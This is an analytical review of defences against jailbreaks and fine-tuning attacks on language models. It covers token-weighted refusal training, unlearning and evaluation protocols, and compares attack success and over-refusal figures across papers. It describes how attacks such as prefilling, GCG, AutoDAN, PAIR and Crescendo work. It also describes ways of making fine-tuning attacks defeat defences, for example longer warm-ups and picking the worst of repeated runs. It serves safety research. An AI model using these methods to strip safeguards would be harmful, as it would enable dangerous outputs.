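Zhao and colleagues tested three changes to the formula. They first replaced the reference model with a jailbroken model that no longer refuses. This should sharpen the contrast, because such a model gives refusal words a very low probability even after a plain harmful request. They also replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which limits how large a weight can become. A sigmoid applied directly to the log-ratio gives $p^*/(p^*+p_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.99 for "cannot" and 0.44 for the filler word in the table. Finally, they tried other values of $\tau$. Robustness to adversarial prompts hardly changed in any of these tests.

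W-DOOR needs little tuning, which makes it easier to use, but the same result weakens the case for the theory behind it. If quite different weights work equally well, the derivation from an optimal model can't be what makes the method succeed. It may be enough to give refusal words somewhat more weight than filler. Or the weights may matter very little, and prefix augmentation and unlearning may account for nearly all of the method's success, which would fit the point about fixed refusal texts.

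Randomly shuffling the weights among the tokens of each refusal could separate these explanations, because it would keep the weights' overall size and spread but remove any connection with meaning. If a model trained with shuffled weights were just as robust, the choice of important tokens would not matter.

Other formulas also favour the same words. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, a model learns from a teacher, and one part of the token weight measures how certain the teacher is:

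$$w_t^{T} = 1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's prediction over $K$ candidate tokens. The weight is 1 if the teacher puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it gives all $K$ tokens equal probability. A grammatical word, such as "to" after "unable", can be as predictable as a decisive one, so the formula multiplies this weight by another that depends on the student model. Both weights were higher on average for safety-critical tokens than for others. This supports the idea that refusal words stand out by several measures, but it doesn't show that W-DOOR's particular measure is necessary.

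### Protecting the first five tokens during later fine-tuning

W-DOOR's weights make important tokens change faster while the developer is aligning the model. A provider that runs a customer's fine-tuning can do the reverse and make important tokens harder to change. Qi and colleagues designed the constrained loss behind their 4.6% result, mentioned earlier, for this purpose. For a customer's answer $y$, it is

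$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how strict the constraint is at position $t$. (Zhao and colleagues use the same symbol for W-DOOR's weights, which have a different role.) Write $r_t$ for the ratio inside the logarithm. The gradient is then the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

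$$\frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

The multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. NPO does the opposite, weakening the updates as a token becomes less likely.

The constraint is strict near the beginning of the answer, with $\beta_t = 0.5$ for the first token and 2 for the next four, and loose afterwards, at 0.1. If fine-tuning has made a harmful token 100 times more likely, the multiplier is 0.18 when that token comes first, 0.0002 when it is one of the next four, and 0.77 when it comes later. The probabilities of early tokens therefore soon stop changing, while the rest of the answer can still adapt to the customer's task.

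Qi and colleagues also applied the same strictness to every token to test whether the position of the constraint matters. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ASR judged by GPT-4. The accuracy column comes from separate runs on GSM8k, the school mathematics dataset. The model scored 25.5% on it before fine-tuning.

| Constraint | ASR, 100 harmful examples | ASR, backdoor with its phrase | GSM8k accuracy |
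|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 on every token | 86.2% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 on every token | 7.2% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| 2 on every token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Strict on the first five only | 4.6% | 10.9% | 37.4% |

The strictest uniform constraint kept the model safe but left it far worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. Protecting just five tokens kept most of the safety and lowered accuracy by about four points. On Gemma 1.1 7B, accuracy did not drop (63.6%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary fine-tuning), and ASR after fine-tuning on the harmful examples fell from 81.6% to 1.9%. The choice of tokens clearly matters here, unlike in W-DOOR's ablations.

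At the start of training, $r_t$ is 1, so the first updates are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a few large ones can break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warm-up. Without it, ASR on Llama-2 was 29.1% instead of 4.6% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, and 69.6% instead of 8.1% after identity-shifting data. They also applied the constraint to their prefix-augmented model, but found no consistent benefit. With warm-up, the combination had a lower ASR than the constraint alone after identity-shifting data (3.0%), but a slightly higher one after the harmful examples (5.2%) and the backdoor (12.7%).

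### PACT: finding the tokens by comparison

A fixed limit of five tokens misses refusals that come later in an answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose which words to protect instead of which positions. Their method, PACT (Preserving safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens), finds those words much as W-DOOR does, by comparing two models:

1. The aligned model answers a set of harmful prompts.
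2. At each position in those answers, the program records how much more probability the aligned model gives each word in the vocabulary than its base model does.
3. It averages these differences over all positions and prompts to get a score $d(v)$ for every token $v$, and keeps the 50 highest as "safety tokens".

W-DOOR uses the ratio between two probabilities, while PACT uses the difference. If a word's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, so W-DOOR would give it more weight than "cannot" in the earlier example. The difference is less than one percentage point, so PACT would ignore it. PACT also gives each word a single score, regardless of where it appears. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and the comma. The last three have little to do with refusal, so PACT's measure is noisy too.

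Wang and colleagues tested whether the 50 tokens affect safety by changing the tokens' scores as the Qwen2.5-7B base model generated text. Adding 5 points to each score cut ASR on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens resulted in 35.0%. But adding 5 points multiplies a token's odds by about 148, which nearly forces the model to write refusal words, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. Banning the safety tokens increased ASR only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model can often decline in other words.

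During a customer's fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty at each position of the training answers. With $S$ for the safety tokens and $p_t(v)$ for the aligned model's probabilities, the penalty compares a weighted target

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_t(u)\,d(u)}$$

with the corresponding probabilities $f_t(v)$ in the model being fine-tuned. The full loss over an answer of $T$ tokens is

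$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PACT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_t\sum_{v\in S} q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{f_t(v)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda = 3$. Because the target multiplies the aligned model's probabilities by $d(v)$, it favours the strongest safety tokens more than the aligned model itself does.

The aligned model is a poor guide for this penalty on harmful training examples, just when PACT needs it. It is given the harmful answer up to the current position, and shallow alignment makes it less likely to refuse once such an answer has begun. PACT therefore runs the aligned model a second time on the answer so far, without the request, and mixes the two sets of scores. The second set counts for more when the fine-tuned model's probability is spread over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of harmful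 context. At the early positions, that set's share can only vary between about 27% and 73%, so even harmless examples get much of the correction. The correction fades later in the answer.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models for three epochs on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, and compared PACT with Qi and colleagues' constraint. The table shows ASR on HarmBench, judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3, with accuracy on the customer's task in brackets. AG News is a dataset for sorting news articles by topic.

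| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constraint on early tokens | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8k | 94.5% (81.7%) | 80.0% (56.0%) | 29.5% (80.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 95.0% (89.9%) | 45.5% (89.3%) | 13.5% (89.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8k | 87.0% (75.6%) | 78.5% (77.6%) | 0.0% (75.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8k | 86.0% (75.7%) | 42.5% (78.6%) | 14.5% (79.8%) |

The early-token constraint did far worse in the PACT team's experiments than in its designers' own. The PACT team used newer models, five times as much harmful data, and much longer training, with about 7,500 small updates compared with a few dozen larger ones. The constraint slows each update, so its protection may fail if training goes on long enough. The PACT team also ran the constraint themselves, and teams rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

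Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 9.5% on HarmBench before any fine-tuning, so PACT made it more cautious than it was originally. The tilted target may be the reason. Wang and colleagues measured only responses to harmful requests and task accuracy, so the extra caution could include refusing harmless requests.

In PACT's ablation, the second reading lowered ASR the most, although the method's name and title emphasize the small set of tokens. On AG News, a penalty over the entire vocabulary left ASR on HarmBench at 73.0%. Restricting it to the safety tokens brought ASR to 69.0%, and weighting them by $d(v)$ brought it to 51.5%. Adding the second reading then cut it to 10.5%, and the fading correction raised it slightly to 13.5%. Each step built on the last, so the experiment didn't test the second reading with the entire vocabulary. The 17.5-point drop from weighting is still better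 evidence that token weights matter than anything in W-DOOR's ablations.

Simply adding safe examples to the customer's data was much less effective than PACT. With 500 safe examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 84.5% after training on AG News, compared with 1.0% with PACT.

### Why these constraints need the provider

Qi and colleagues' loss and PACT both replace the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and both need the aligned model throughout the run to supply probabilities for comparison. PACT takes 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses 1.8 times as much memory. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can accept this overhead and impose the loss on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the model can avoid both constraints by training with ordinary cross-entropy. W-DOOR applies its token weights before the model is released, so it doesn't need the fine-tuning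 provider's cooperation, but it doesn't constrain the probabilities of the important tokens during later fine-tuning.

Even if a model keeps its refusal words, a provider probably can't assume that the rest of the answer is safe. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which tests a way of steering models as they write, reports that some unsteered models give a standard refusal and then supply the harmful content, for example on SORRY-Bench requests about fraud and privacy. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No, of course I can!* that a fine-tuning attack can leave the opening refusal in place and still make the model comply.

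## How well do the combined methods resist attacks through prompts?

Zhao and colleagues tested DOOR and W-DOOR on prefilling attacks, on adversarial text that an automated search adds to the request, and on conversations that escalate over several turns. They mention fine-tuning attacks only in their review of related work, and the published tests of Eraser and Safe Unlearning also cover only attacks through prompts.

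The same few attacks appear in all these tests. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes an agreeable reply likely when added to the end of a harmful request. AutoDAN repeatedly alters whole prompts in readable English and keeps the most successful ones. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure.

### Eraser on familiar topics

Eraser tests Llama-2-7b-Chat against four attacks, GCG, AutoDAN, AIM and PAP. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt that was popular on a website for sharing such prompts. In PAP, another model rewrites the request in five persuasive ways, and only the most harmful of the five answers counts. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded every answer from 1 to 5, and any grade above 2 counted as a successful attack.

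*Eraser* reports results on the 520 AdvBench requests in its training data and on 417 new requests that cover the same topics in different words. The table shows ASR on the new requests and average accuracy on seven general tests. The middle row is a model trained to refuse adversarial prompts collected from successful attacks on the original model.

| Model | AIM | AutoDAN | GCG | PAP | General accuracy |
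|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.7% | 44.4% | 17.7% | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| Refusal training on attack prompts | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 18.0% | 61.3% |
| Eraser | 0.5% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 63.8% |

PAP is the fairest comparison because the refusal-trained model had seen AIM, AutoDAN and GCG prompts during training. Eraser resisted PAP better than that model did, and it also kept the original model's general ability. But the new requests covered topics from the training data, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of harm. The AutoDAN search also stopped after 20 steps, and a longer search might have found more successful attacks.

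Unlearning could make a model look safe by damaging it until it can't follow instructions. Eraser tests for this by replacing the harmful answers with random tokens. Gradient ascent alone on these tokens cut AIM's success rate on AdvBench from 19.6% to 5.4%, but general accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.7%. Adding the two preserving terms restored accuracy, but AIM's success rate returned to 19.0%. With real harmful answers, the full method cut the success rate to 0.6% with no loss of accuracy. Eraser's protection therefore depends on the content it unlearns, at least against AIM. These results are also a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate reported without a test of general ability.

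### Harmful answers outside the training data

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested whether unlearning extends to new topics. They tested the models on the 100 HarmBench requests in the training data and on 100 new ones. They claim to have found a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearns how to steal may also unlearn how to build a bomb.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 unseen requests. The classifier released with HarmBench scored the answers. The last column shows over-refusal, measured as how often the model refused 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. Circuit breakers, a related defence, push the model's internal states away from those that lead to harmful answers.

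| Training | Plain request | Hand-written disguises | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Prefilling | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 91.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 17.0% | 54.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 14.0% | 0% | 35.6% |
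| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% | 0% | 29.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 0% | 5.2% |

The starting model is weaker than the public Llama because the researchers first fine-tuned it on the same harmless conversations as the other models, to isolate the effect of the safety training.

Safe Unlearning protected Llama about as well on unseen requests as on the ones in its training data. PAIR succeeded on 15% of the unseen requests and 14% of the familiar ones. The gap was wider for Mistral 7B, at 26% and 17%. The safety training reduced general ability only slightly, with MMLU scores falling by less than a point on both models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report a similar pattern for three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

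The comparison with refusal training makes unlearning look better than it should, because the refusal training was weak. After it, Llama still complied with 16% of the plain requests in its own training set, and Mistral with 25%. The refusal training also included no harmful openings.

The two DPO rows show that lowering $\beta$ alone made DPO about as robust as Safe Unlearning and stopped prefilling attacks from working altogether. This bears on the argument for DOOR because Zhao and colleagues ran DPO only at $\beta = 0.5$, so their DPO results may reflect a poor choice of $\beta$ as much as a flaw in the loss. However, the small-$\beta$ version refused over a third of the harmless prompts.

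Unlearning one harmful answer may affect others because they are similar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that Llama's internal states for harmful answers cluster together, apart from those for harmless ones. Harmful answers also share phrases and steps. In an answer to an unseen request about hiring a killer, training cut the probability of the word "criminal" from 51% to 0.004%. It also cut the probability of "Here" as the first word of another harmful answer from 23% to almost zero, but left it at about 93% for an answer about Japanese business etiquette.

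This last contrast suggests that the model learned to suppress a type of answer in harmful contexts, but it doesn't show that the model lost the underlying facts. The trained Llama and Mistral models also gave useful answers to 97% and 99%, respectively, of 100 harmless questions that drew on related knowledge, such as the legal uses of a virtual private network. That is good for users, but it also means that much of the related knowledge is intact.

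The effect is also weaker for some kinds of harm. PAIR often succeeded with requests for persuasive articles, such as one that denies the scale of a genocide. Unlearning one such article does little to prevent another, because the two can make entirely different arguments, whereas two guides to building the same device share most of their steps. The researchers also ran GCG on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a test based on regulations and company policies. There, Safe Unlearning was also less effective against subtle harms, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, and against requests whose harmfulness depends on the context.

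### The DOOR results

For the prefilling test, Zhao and colleagues took SORRY-Bench requests that were not in the training set and started each reply with 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. They ran GCG and AutoDAN on HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours. For the multi-turn test they used Crescendo, a program that starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge every attack.

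The table below shows their results. "Augmented refusal" means refusal training with prefix augmentation and no unlearning. The four columns after the method show ASR, where lower is better. The HellaSwag column shows accuracy, and the XSTest column shows the share of prompts refused.

| Model | Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
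| Llama-3-8B | Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| | Augmented refusal | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| | DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| | DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| | Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| | TAR | 53.6% | 35.9% | 57.8% | 51.1% | 52.2% | 30.2% |
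| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
| | Augmented refusal | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| | DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| | DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

W-DOOR resisted prefilling best on both models. On Llama, however, circuit breakers resisted the other three attacks better, with a wide margin on the multi-turn attack. The circuit-breaker model had trained on data in the style of HarmBench, which may explain why it resisted GCG and AutoDAN so well. That explanation is weaker for the multi-turn attack, whose requests came from SORRY-Bench.

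TAR's poor results are not very informative. It was designed to keep safeguards in place when someone fine-tunes the model, and Zhao and colleagues used a version made for hazardous biology, so there is no reason to expect it to stop an ordinary role-play prompt.

Zhao and colleagues argue that prefilling is a reliable measure of general robustness because methods rank the same way on the other attacks. Their table doesn't support this very well. On both models, DPO did far worse than augmented refusal on prefilling but slightly better on GCG. On Gemma, DOOR came second on prefilling but did worse than both DPO and augmented refusal in long conversations.

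### What does each part of DOOR add?

Starting from the original model, augmented refusal, DOOR and W-DOOR each add one part to the previous step. The table shows how much each step changes the attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points.

| Model | Added part | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Augmented refusal | −47.6 | −16.4 | −6.2 | −1.0 |
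| | Unlearning | −1.6 | −5.0 | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| | Token weights | −2.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Augmented refusal | −33.6 | −3.4 | −7.8 | −4.9 |
| | Unlearning | −0.1 | −5.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| | Token weights | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −17.8 |

Augmented refusal accounts for 93% of W-DOOR's total improvement against prefilling attacks for Llama and more than 98% for Gemma. Unlearning and the token weights each add so little against these attacks that their gains could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report only single values, without the spread across repeated runs needed to check.

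Unlearning helps more against GCG, where it lowers ASR by five points on both models. With 400 test behaviours, that drop is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is suggestive on each model and a little more convincing because it appears on both. This makes sense because GCG works by getting the model to start its answer with an agreeable word, and NPO makes such a word less likely. The token weights add almost nothing against GCG or AutoDAN.

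Unlearning can help against prefilling. Safe Unlearning reduced the attack's success rate to 0% without training on any harmful openings. NPO contributes little in DOOR because prefix augmentation already stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The token weights may also help the unlearning. On the training data, W-DOOR lowered the probability of harmful tokens at later positions more than the other methods did. Its designers suggest that some unimportant words in a refusal also occur in harmful answers, so raising their probability works against the unlearning. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

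### How hard were the attacks?

Zhao and colleagues searched for GCG and AutoDAN prompts on the original models, then reused them on every defended version. A prompt tailored to one model may fail on another simply because training has changed the weights. An attacker who could download a DOOR model would run the search on that model instead. The GCG and AutoDAN figures are therefore best read as measuring resistance to reused prompts, and a fresh search might succeed more often. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe their searches as adaptive, which makes their test of Safe Unlearning harder to pass in this respect.

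The prefilling test also closely resembles the training data. Both use requests from the same SORRY-Bench categories and harmful openings written by a jailbroken model. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have judged some harmful answers harmless because its instructions mention violence and other dangers, hate speech, sexual content and harassment, but not fraud or privacy, which SORRY-Bench also covers.

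The multi-turn test on Llama contained only 94 conversations, so an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The model trained with W-DOOR gave harmful final answers in 42 conversations and the original model in 49, a difference that could easily be chance. On Gemma the counts are 35 and 56, a difference less likely to be chance. The appendix lists only 68 Gemma conversations, but the published rates match whole numbers out of 101 and cannot come from 68, so the list is probably incomplete.

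Zhao and colleagues kept only conversations in which Crescendo's judge had rated the original model's final answer harmful. Their own judge then rated the original model's final answers harmful only about half the time. Either the two judges often disagree or the model often gives a different answer on a second attempt. The original model also wrote all the intermediate replies, so a defended model had no chance to refuse early and change the course of the conversation.

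W-DOOR reportedly becomes more robust as conversations get longer, while other methods become less robust. This trend needs a larger test, because only 12 of the 94 Llama conversations had seven turns or more, and only one had ten.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so over-refusal matters as much as the attack results. Eraser refused only 13 of 150 harmless questions about harmful topics, such as what legal risks an act might bring, compared with 12 for the original model and almost half for the model trained to refuse attack prompts.

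Safe Unlearning was much less consistent, raising over-refusal from 2.8% to 7.2% on Mistral but from 4.0% to 29.6% on Llama, which would make the Llama model irritating to use. Circuit breakers gave similar protection on Llama with an over-refusal rate of 5.2%, but they often produced nonsense where Safe Unlearning gave a fluent refusal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect that adding harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data would reduce over-refusal.

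The XSTest figures for DOOR are harder to interpret because they probably mix correct refusals with mistaken ones. Zhao and colleagues say they measured refusals on 350 safe prompts, but XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that a model ought to refuse. Every XSTest rate in the DOOR table matches a whole number of refusals out of 450, and several are impossible with 350, so the rates appear to cover the whole test. Even the original models refused over 40%, while comparable models in other papers refuse between 2% and 5%.

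W-DOOR refused 44.0% of prompts on both models, compared with 40.7% for DOOR. If these rates are out of 450 prompts, W-DOOR refused 15 more. If all 15 were mistakes, over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts would be six percentage points higher, but some may have been correct refusals of unsafe prompts. Each method has the same rate on both models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that W-DOOR may refuse too much. They suggest this happens because prefix augmentation cuts the harmful answer at a random point, which leaves some openings too short to contain anything harmful. The model then learns to switch to a refusal after harmless words, and the token weights strengthen this tendency. In their training curves for Gemma, most of the robustness came in the first epoch, while over-refusal tended to fall as training continued. They take this as a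 sign that longer training helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

General ability declined slightly. On Llama, W-DOOR kept nearly all of the original model's HellaSwag accuracy, slightly more than DOOR did. On Gemma, both lost about three points, and augmented refusal training without unlearning lost somewhat less.

### An outside test of W-DOOR

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) ran W-DOOR on Gemma-2-2B in *Addition by Subtraction* to compare it with their own defence, ABS-Align. ABS-Align switches off the neurons most involved in refusals during preference training, so that other parts of the model have to learn to refuse. It restores those neurons afterwards.

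Both defences were tested on SORRY-Bench's harmful requests rewritten in ten ways, including slang, misspellings, role-play and appeals to experts. W-DOOR lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 41.6% to 35.4%, and ABS-Align lowered it to 13.2%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 9% with W-DOOR and to 4% with ABS-Align.

W-DOOR's small improvement is surprising because Zhao and colleagues trained it on 180 SORRY-Bench requests. If Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used the same training data, many of the test requests were rewordings of ones the model had already learned to refuse. The most likely reason for the weak result is the type of attack. Prefix augmentation prepares the model for replies that already have a harmful opening, but these prompts disguise the request in ordinary language and leave the reply empty. Safe Unlearning was also weakest against PAIR, which rewrites requests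 in ordinary language.

The researchers who developed ABS-Align, a competing method, ran this comparison. They used the training settings published for W-DOOR, which is reasonable, but they had more opportunity to tune their own method. They also report training ABS-Align on 150 harmless XSTest prompts and measuring over-refusal on the remaining 100, an advantage W-DOOR did not have. W-DOOR's increase amounts to only seven extra refusals out of 100 prompts, though Zhao and colleagues also found a higher refusal rate.

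Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also attacked the model's internals, scoring responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully harmful answer. TwinBreak, which disables the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, scored 0.71 on the original Gemma and 0.62 on W-DOOR. Another attack, which removes a single direction associated with refusal from the model's internal states, scored 0.80 on the original and 0.55 on W-DOOR. W-DOOR did better against NeuroStrike, which chooses the neurons to disable in a different way, reducing the score from 0.50 to 0.19. All three attacks require access to the weights, but none trains the model further, and they excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study.

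## How is resistance to later fine-tuning measured?

Researchers measure resistance to fine-tuning by attacking a defended model and an undefended one. They fine-tune both on the same data, then compare how often each gives harmful answers. Small choices in this procedure can affect whether a defence appears to work.

### The standard protocol

Huang and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in 2024 and has grown since, describe the usual test for a fine-tuning service:

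1. The researcher aligns one model with the defence and another with ordinary refusal training.
2. The researcher builds a customer's dataset of $n$ examples. A fraction $p$ (the harmful ratio) is harmful. The rest comes from an ordinary task, such as SST2, which asks for the sentiment of short texts.
3. The researcher fine-tunes both models on this dataset with the same settings.
4. Each fine-tuned model answers a new set of harmful requests, and a classifier labels the answers. The researcher also measures accuracy on the customer's task.

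The main result is the harmful score, the percentage of answers that the classifier marks as harmful. For $N$ test requests $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, it is

$$\text{HS} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i, y_i)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Many papers use the classifier released with BeaverTails, a large set of harmful requests with both safe and harmful answers. Others use GPT-4 or a keyword search, and they may call the result an attack success rate or a harmfulness score. Some average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting flagged answers. If a classifier gives every answer a 40% chance of being harmful and flags those above 50%, the average is 40 but the harmful score is zero.

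Task accuracy measures how well the model learns the task the customer is fine-tuning it for. Without this measure, a defence that stopped the model from learning anything would look perfect.

Researchers often take the examples for the defence, the attack and the final test from BeaverTails, so they have to keep the three sets separate. Huang and colleagues also point out that some researchers start from a base model and align it themselves, while others start from a model such as Llama-2-7b-Chat, which already has Meta's safety training. Harmful scores from the two kinds of study aren't directly comparable.

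### What a higher harmful ratio does

Huang and colleagues found that a higher $p$ raises the harmful score in an experiment on the Llama-2-7B base model. They aligned the model on 1,000 BeaverTails examples, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples that mixed SST2 with harmful data. The aligned model resisted slightly better than one without safety training, but its resistance broke down once the ratio of harmful data was high enough.

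Two other measurements help explain the rise. As $p$ increased, the model's loss on the refusals it had learned during alignment also increased, so the model was losing those refusals. In a separate run on purely harmful data, the loss also fell on harmful answers outside the training data, so the attack affects requests beyond those the attacker included.

The size of an attack depends on the number of examples $n$ and the number of epochs, as well as the harmful ratio $p$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.1$, there are 100 harmful examples, so over 20 epochs the model trains on a harmful example 2,000 times. A dataset of 5,000 examples with $p = 0.02$ also contains 100 harmful examples, but the model trains on far more harmless examples between them. A test should therefore report all three values.

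The learning rate in this experiment also favoured safety. Huang and colleagues chose $10^{-5}$ partly because it was enough to learn SST2 without raising the harmful score much. A provider might well do the same, but an attacker with the weights would not. Fine-tuning on SST2 alone hardly changed the harmful score, unlike fine-tuning on the harmless data in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues also used LoRA instead of updating all the weights, so tests on "harmless data" can differ greatly between papers.

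### The same attack, run five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two defences with strong published results, using the models that each defence's developers had released. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal states on harmful text resemble random noise. TAR, which Zhao and colleagues also tested against prompt-based attacks, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

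The original test of RepNoise presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the most harmful model, so the worst run matters more than the average.

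A later evaluation of TAR tested a version trained to forget hazardous biology, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the later evaluation, each attack was run five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

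Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues made other small changes, such as replacing the original teams' training code with a widely used public program. A longer warm-up and a gradual reduction in the learning rate made attacks on TAR succeed consistently. TAR had produced huge gradients in the first few updates, which apparently ruined the model before it could relearn anything, and the longer warm-up avoided this. A warm-up can therefore help an attacker against TAR, even though it protects refusals during harmless fine-tuning.

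A new defence also needs to be tested against both full and low-rank updates, because it is hard to predict which will be more damaging. TAR's developers reported that LoRA largely broke TAR in a setting where the corresponding full fine-tuning attack had been less successful. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was more damaging than LoRA for ordinary Llama 3.1.

The attack can also work without the forgotten material. Training the TAR model on biology text it was meant to retain recovered much of its WMDP score.

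The format of a question can change the result. The standard WMDP test omits the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and compares the model's scores for the four answer letters. An early version of TAR performed at chance on this test. When Qi and colleagues added the template and read the full answers, the same version scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it often answered basic biology questions with nonsense.

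According to Huang and colleagues, this study's claims were very controversial. The reruns are hard to dismiss because they used the original models, and their results included the published figures within a wider range. However, they cover only two defences and concern the worst case. A defence that fails in one run out of five may still protect against accidental damage or make an attack harder.

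### A benchmark that searches for the worst attack

Comparing defences across papers is difficult when each team chooses its own attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with the same nine attacks. Six attacks train on harmful data, two train on harmless data, and one changes the model's internal states as it runs. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 training configurations.

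The benchmark reports the highest harmfulness score an attack reaches while preserving most of the model's ability. StrongREJECT, a judge that also accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is, scores each response from 0 to 1. A result counts only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, drops by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, Qwen3-8B reached a high harmfulness score while its exam accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, which would make it a poor assistant for any purpose.

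Every model, including the five with published defences, had a worst score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models. Under malicious attacks, four of these defences had average scores within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR did slightly better on Llama, lowering the average from 0.85 to 0.79. The tests did not include DOOR.

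Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores makes a model look somewhat more harmful than it would if the winning attack were repeated. The ability check is also noisy because it uses only 560 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, the permitted drop is 4.5 percentage points, about twice the standard error of its score. Neither problem is large enough to explain why nearly every defence performed like the undefended model.

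The choice of judge also matters. When an attack raised the StrongREJECT score, scores on three other safety tests tended to rise too, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. Two tests with a correlation of 0.54 could still rank defences differently.

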